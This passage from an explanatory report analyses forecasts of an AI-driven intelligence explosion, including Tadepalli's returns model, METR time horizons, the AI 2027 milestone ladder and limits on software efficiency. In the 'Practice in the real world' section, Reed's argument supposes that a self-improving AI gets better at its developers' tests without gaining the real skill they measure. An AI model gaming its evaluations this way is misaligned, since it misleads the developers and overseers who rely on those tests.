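His central estimate of k is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people (1 − 2^(−1.31)). If people still had to do half of all research, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 3% after three. Three doublings would take 13 months at the recent rate.

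Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a company in a software-only loop would not have. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. With growth rates in continuously compounded terms, the horizon has grown by 1.93 a year and research staff by 0.86, which gives

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5,

or 3.45 before he rounds the inputs. Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. In plainer terms, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

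Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that met both conditions, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share.

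The figure of 3.45 is also rather optimistic. The median of his simulations is 2.01, because nearly three-quarters of the values he drew for both k and σ were below his central estimates. Even so, tasks that need people were the obstacle less often than the cost of running AI, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

Efficiency is also the most uncertain input. Tadepalli combines four estimates of its growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest estimate includes only software improvements that work equally well at any scale. Efficiency returns would be about 0.1 using that estimate alone and roughly 1.25 if it were left out. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

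### Are longer tasks harder?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether task length is a good measure of difficulty for AI. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, using a statistical model that lets difficulty rise unevenly with length. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Outside that range, each doubling of length added a roughly constant amount of difficulty. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

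This partly supports Tadepalli, who uses the Pareto distribution only for tasks longer than four hours. But GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came in the range below four hours, where growth is easier. Using METR's slower growth rate for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, would reduce capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.3.

A pattern in METR's tasks may not hold for research in general, because the tasks are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and require little outside context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that real AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether an improvement worked. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It concludes that a time horizon summarises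 performance on one benchmark and depends on the kind of task and the people used for comparison. Quick decisions, such as which project to fund, may also be among the last things AI learns to do well.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues report that the autonomous share of R&D work there rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so the remaining share fell by about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. With a k of 1.31 and a horizon that doubles every 131 days, it should have fallen by about two-thirds. If Anthropic's slower rate were right, capability returns would be about 1 instead of 3.45.

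That comparison probably understates what AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" to mean that AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost. They distinguish this from actual automation, which slow adoption or regulation can delay. Even so, the gap is large enough that 3.45 seems too high to me.

### The longest tasks

The Pareto assumption determines how fast AI takes over the last human tasks. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. Only 15 took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. AI research projects can last for months, so he is extrapolating far beyond his data.

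Tadepalli's estimate of k is 0.52 when he includes all tasks over one hour, 0.73 for those over two hours, and 1.31 for those over four. If the distribution were truly Pareto above one hour, these estimates would be about the same. The rise may come partly from missing data. METR's suite has 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but METR has measured times for only five of them. Tadepalli leaves out the rest, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are and raises the estimate of k. With a k of 0.52, each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining human work.

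The Pareto distribution also implies that no research tasks will always need people. Suppose instead that 5% of research always needs a person, however long the horizon grows, perhaps because the law requires human approval or because nobody trusts AI to judge its own safety. At σ = 0.61, the limit on research would still be about 2,200 times what the human staff could do alone, but at σ = 0 it would be only 20 times.

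### How replaceable is human work?

Tadepalli acknowledges that no estimate of σ exists for human and AI researchers. He takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy. Such models rely on evidence about how easily machines replace workers across the economy. He allows values from 0 to 0.83. At 90% automation, the ceiling is 10 times the human staff's output if σ is 0, 100 times if σ is 0.5, and about 760,000 times if σ is 0.83.

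His conclusion is less sensitive than the ceiling. If σ were 0 and everything else stayed at its central value, capability returns would be about 1.3. If only k changed, to 0.52, they would be about 1.4. They fall below 1, to about 0.5, only when both change. So in this model, it takes both pessimistic assumptions about human bottlenecks to rule out an explosion.

Tadepalli also keeps σ constant, however much of the research AI does. But σ might fall as automation advances, if AI takes over the replaceable tasks first and leaves people with work that nothing can substitute for. It might also rise, if companies redesign their research to need less of whatever people still have to supply.

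A more serious omission is compute for experiments. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a company could meet both conditions and still have too few chips to test its ideas. The 49% therefore refers only to simulations in which AI labour grows fast enough, assuming experiments never run short of compute. In the other direction, the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, because it treats AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions merely as a more efficient worker on that task.

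### Gains that run out

Tadepalli's tasks recur. Once AI can debug a training run, it can debug every later one. In the apple-picking model of Cunningham and Shetty, by contrast, somebody can make each improvement only once. People can eventually reach every apple, but a robot can reach only a share p of them. The share of apples left on the tree is

p × e^(−h−a) + (1−p) × e^(−h),

where h and a measure how much picking people and robots have done.

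Suppose a tree has 100 apples, half of them within the robot's reach, and people have already picked 40 evenly from top to bottom. Of the 60 that remain, the robot quickly picks the 30 low ones. A second robot of the same height would find nothing within reach. People then return to the other 30, picking the same percentage of what remains each month as they did before. The robot has brought a one-time jump in progress but no lasting increase in pace.

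Cunningham and Shetty's examples fit this pattern. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days improving the training code for a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of about 11%. Most of these were small adjustments to settings that Karpathy had missed when he tuned the code by hand. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, people invented a training method, Muon, that cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

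At that time, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent's work on such a problem was worth between a week and a month of professional effort. Running the agent again would not produce another week's worth. Much stronger models have appeared since, so agents can probably reach a larger share of the possible improvements now. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI brings another jump, and frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth, fast progress.

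Each jump can also lead to another, because better AI research makes the next robot taller. Suppose each extra centimetre of height brings three more apples within reach, and each apple makes the next robot half a centimetre taller. Each centimetre then leads to another 1.5 centimetres, and progress accelerates. If the tree has only one apple per centimetre, each centimetre leads to only half a centimetre more, and progress dies out until people find something new. Whether progress continues depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current models' reach, and nobody can count those in advance.

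AI research probably contains both kinds of work. Every project needs someone to debug code and analyse results, so AI that can do these things helps indefinitely, as in Tadepalli's model. But a company can remove a particular inefficiency from its training code only once. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out how AI helps human researchers, so their model understates AI's effect on the pace between jumps.

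### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Their July 2026 model covers hardware research as well as software. Its condition is less strict than Tadepalli's because the AI workforce can grow through the slower feedback loops of chip design and investment as well as through efficiency gains. But the human share of tasks still has to shrink in both hardware and software research.

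*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result for the whole economy. In its model, automation depends on data and, under certain assumptions, spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect even when tasks are complements. The economy approaches full automation in the long run. Like Davidson and colleagues' result, this shows that a bottleneck can keep shrinking fast enough to offset its drag on growth, but not that it will do so in AI research.

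Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point indirect, because nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Anthropic's catalogue of its own R&D work by task category comes closest, but the company has published only the totals. Ratings for each category, repeated every few months, would show whether the human share is shrinking in every category or whether the same few tasks still need people each time.

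## When would a large AI workforce become a superintelligent one?

A large AI workforce becomes superintelligent when its members greatly outperform the best people at virtually all cognitive work. Running more copies of the same model isn't enough. A company might run so many automated researchers of average ability that they produce more than all human researchers combined, while a few humans still solve problems that no copy can. Enough copies might together count as a collective superintelligence, but most forecasts are about individual systems.

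Forecasters mostly expect the large workforce to come first and to develop the better model that replaces it.

### The AI 2027 ladder

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (April 2025) estimated how long a large AI workforce would take to become superintelligent in *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote. The forecast has four milestones, each with a multiplier for software progress alone.

| Milestone | Definition | Progress multiplier |
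|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same numbers and speed, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same numbers and speed, with a lead over the company's best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median one | 250 |
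| Artificial superintelligence | At every cognitive task, a lead over the best professional twice as large as the best professional's lead over the median one | 2,000 |

These leads are ratios, so if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent researcher's work has to be worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's.

A company with superhuman coders has a large AI workforce but not a superintelligent one, because people still choose the experiments that its thousands of fast agents run. Superintelligent researchers are far better than people, but only at AI research. The last milestone is the only one that meets Bostrom's condition of breadth.

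For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or extra training compute. They then divided that time by the multiplier, which rises during the step. To get the dates, they assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

| Next milestone | Time for people alone | Time with AI | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
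| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 4 months | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 4 months | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 2 months | April 2028 | December 2027 |

At 250 times human speed, 95 years of work takes about four and a half months, and at 2,000 times it takes 17 days. Two months is a plausible figure in between. But the 95-year estimate has an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

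To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. The jump from median to best therefore multiplies total research by 15/10, or 1.5. Two more jumps of the same size would bring the total to 15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years, which is 19 more than the first 15. If the jump from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19.

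The multipliers are also rough. For the superhuman researcher, three methods gave 417, 26 and 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25 partly because 417 felt too high. The method that gave 26 starts with a sevenfold gain from researchers working 30 times as fast on the same compute. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. The total is then roughly halved because the copies lack variety.

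### What the forecasters changed

The forecasters' new model from December 2025, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. This is about five years later than the old model's date with comparable settings. A smaller boost from AI before that milestone accounts for about two of those years.

Lifland explained part of the error in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The old model assumed that AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software, although each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The mistake affected the predicted date of the superhuman coder but not the calculation of later gaps, which compares people and AI from the same starting point. Lifland thinks the main weakness in that calculation is the guesses about how long people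 would need without AI.

The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At this milestone, which is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its next update, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

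That update also slowed the later takeoff somewhat, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect. Three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, based on task length, programmers' productivity and company revenue, gave similar answers. The forecasters find this mildly reassuring, but they chose the settings for all three and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

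The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. On its default path, superintelligence arrives in 2030, more than two years later than in *AI 2027*. In the recommended plan, the United States and China delay it until 2040 through what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. The project's current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so government action could make all their dates too early.

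### From quantity to quality

Lifland expects a very fast takeoff to depend mostly on research taste. He recalled on AXRP that, in the new model, unlimited coding labour speeds up software research about 15-fold if taste stays at today's level. After that, compute for experiments is the bottleneck. Better taste raises the value of every experiment, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments.

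The new model has a simple condition for progress to accelerate through taste alone. Suppose that each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI researchers' taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, and that it takes 10^β times as much accumulated research to achieve. Progress accelerates if

M > β.

This is the earlier condition r > 1, with r = M/β. If M is 0.5 and β is 0.4, for example, each tenfold gain takes about 79% as long as the last. If β is 0.6 instead, each takes about 26% longer than the last.

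In the December 2025 version, 38% of simulations met the condition. If only taste improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. The original *AI 2027* method implied that each doubling would take about 30% less time than the last. Growth in compute can still produce a fast takeoff, and Lifland gave a 60% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years.

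To estimate M, the forecasters combine the gap in taste between median and top researchers with how fast AI has moved through the human range at other skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland originally put the gap at a factor of 3.25, based on a survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Two jumps of that size multiply research speed by about ten, which is how they got from 25 to 250. Lifland's latest figure for the gap is a factor of 4.

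They also guessed that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people, partly because the best human researchers are far ahead of the median, with no sign of a ceiling. But if one human experiment in 20 succeeds, choosing only successful experiments would give just a 20-fold improvement, and each success would also have to be worth 50 times as much. That might happen if AI found an entirely new way to train models, but the gap between good and excellent human researchers is weak evidence that it would.

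A company would also need a way to teach taste. It could have AI agents manage teams that try to replicate a paper, or ask them to predict an experiment's result. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that superhuman coders would already have the necessary skills and a 25% chance that new training tasks would supply them without more compute. They gave a 30% chance that the training would need much more compute, and another 30% that it would require solving a scientific problem, such as how to learn from much less data.

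Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, suggest some progress. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. This is consistent with existing tests, where AI does worse at judging whole research proposals.

### Few geniuses and many experts

The first AI to match top experts might be too expensive to run in large numbers. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Greenblatt points out that a model may be able to do harder tasks if it uses more computation to reason. A company could then reach expert level sooner, but only by spending a great deal on each AI worker.

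Greenblatt imagines a company with $15 million of compute an hour. If a top expert costs $300 an hour and an equally capable AI costs $3,000, the company can run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Each AI can work about four hours for every hour a person works, so together they do the work of about 20,000 experts. Earlier estimates for the same stage of development were in the tens or hundreds of millions of experts.

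The shortage probably wouldn't last. If efficiency improved 50-fold a year, the 20,000 workers would become a million within a year, and Greenblatt thought the shortage could plausibly end within three months. By then, the company could give some workers as much compute as an expert-level one used to need, and perhaps get work far beyond any human's. It would then have a few superhuman workers alongside many expert-level ones.

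Suppose a company has a million chips for running AI researchers, and each level of ability takes 100 times as much computation as the one below. The table shows how many workers it could run if it used all its chips for one level.

| Level of ability | At first | After a 50-fold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competent researcher | 1 million | 50 million |
| Top expert | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Far above any human | 100 | 5,000 |

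After the gain, the company could run 400,000 experts on 80% of its chips and 1,000 superhuman researchers on the other 20%. With λ = 0.5, running 100,000 fewer experts would slow research by about 11%. The superhuman researchers would therefore be worth having if their choice of experiments made everyone else's work at least 12% more valuable.

The factor of 100 is an assumption. If extra thinking stopped helping at expert level, the bottom row would be empty until the company trained a better model. Greenblatt warns against assuming that thinking time can efficiently replace training.

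### How far software can improve

The final size and ability of the workforce also depend on how much software can improve. Davidson and Houlden put the possible gain in training efficiency at between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold. They based this range on the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of learning. They assumed that the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10,000 times as much to train, or 10²⁸ FLOP, but allowed for anything from 100 to a million times as much.

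They then estimated how much more efficient learning could become than it is in people.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
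| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination among AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these give about 10⁴ to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap.

The largest entry depends on whether the Chinchilla rule for language models applies to brains. The rule would call for 20 pieces of data per synapse, but a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in perhaps 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Without this entry, the product would fall to between about 700 and a billion.

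Even the lower limit would allow a very different workforce. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Greenblatt, suggest that a million-fold gain could turn 30,000 top experts thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would be ahead of the best human by about three times the gap between a top and a median expert. *AI 2027* requires a lead of only twice that gap for a researcher to count as superintelligent.

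A workforce that began at the level of the company's average employee would need nearly all of a million-fold gain in efficiency to become superintelligent at AI research. If efficiency could rise only a million-fold, the workforce might get there slowly, because improvements become harder to find near the limit. Epoch AI's GATE model sets a lower default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency. Under that limit, better software alone probably wouldn't be enough, and the company would also need more chips.

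Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance that the software intelligence explosion will be faster than in *AI 2027*'s median forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that studies of software efficiency miss new abilities. Such studies measure how little compute new methods need to match an old result, but some old methods could never match the new ones, however much compute they used. They suggest that even billions of years of study wouldn't make the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as good as the best chess programs.

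### Practice in the real world

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow about two months for superintelligent AI researchers to become superintelligent at everything else, partly because they expect many of the skills to transfer. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would take much longer. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its developers' tests without improving as much at the work those tests are meant to measure.

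Programmers have left a vast record of actual programming online, while people in most other jobs have left mainly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to learning chess from commentary instead of games. AI that learns from far fewer examples wouldn't solve this problem if no examples exist. He thinks simulations wouldn't solve it either, because nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a product before they have seen it.

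An AI workforce could help with part of the problem. Reed cites Mechanize, a training company where an engineer may spend a week building an exercise to correct one weakness in a model. A million AI engineers could build a million such exercises a week. But the engineers would still need to know what good performance looks like, which is much easier for a program with tests than for a business negotiation.

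AI may not need much practice in each job if it learns quickly once it starts. Reed doubts that researchers could develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Even so, 5,000 copies working in different companies would gain almost a century of combined experience in a week. That could make up for missing data in work where results come quickly, such as sales calls, but it wouldn't reveal the five-year effects of a medical treatment any sooner.

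Reed's objection is therefore strongest against the two-month gap at the top of the ladder. It is weaker against superintelligence at AI research, where the company can run real experiments on its own chips. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but expects it to come through the gradual use of AI across the economy.

### How much would extra intelligence help?

Superintelligent workers might also achieve less than their ability suggests. Noah Smith discusses this possibility in another Noahpinion post, written after AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem. He observes that daily life and employment have changed little despite such results.

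The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly round. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how accurate many predictions can be. If the best possible forecaster could call 75% of close elections correctly and human experts manage 73%, a superintelligence could beat the experts by only two percentage points.

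But a limit in election forecasting is weak evidence of a limit in AI research, where better methods have repeatedly produced large gains. Smith also expects AI to be very valuable even if it never becomes much cleverer than people. Companies can build more of it whenever they like, and it can learn from more data than any person could handle. For example, it might pick up the thousands of small tricks that factory workers use but never write down, or find patterns in nature that are too complicated for people to understand but reliable enough to use. The benefit of building more AI comes from quantity, while the other benefits may require AI to have some abilities that people lack, without being better than people at everything.

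Smith's view that superintelligence has already arrived conflicts with the definitions in *AI 2027*. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a forecast of superintelligence means. An AI that can prove theorems that no mathematician can, but can't run a small business, would count as superintelligent for Smith but not under the *AI 2027* definitions.

Even *AI 2027*'s progress multipliers become hard to interpret at the highest capability levels. A multiplier of 2,000 means AI does in one year what people would need 2,000 years to do. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that if people could never make a particular discovery, the multiplier for it would be infinite.
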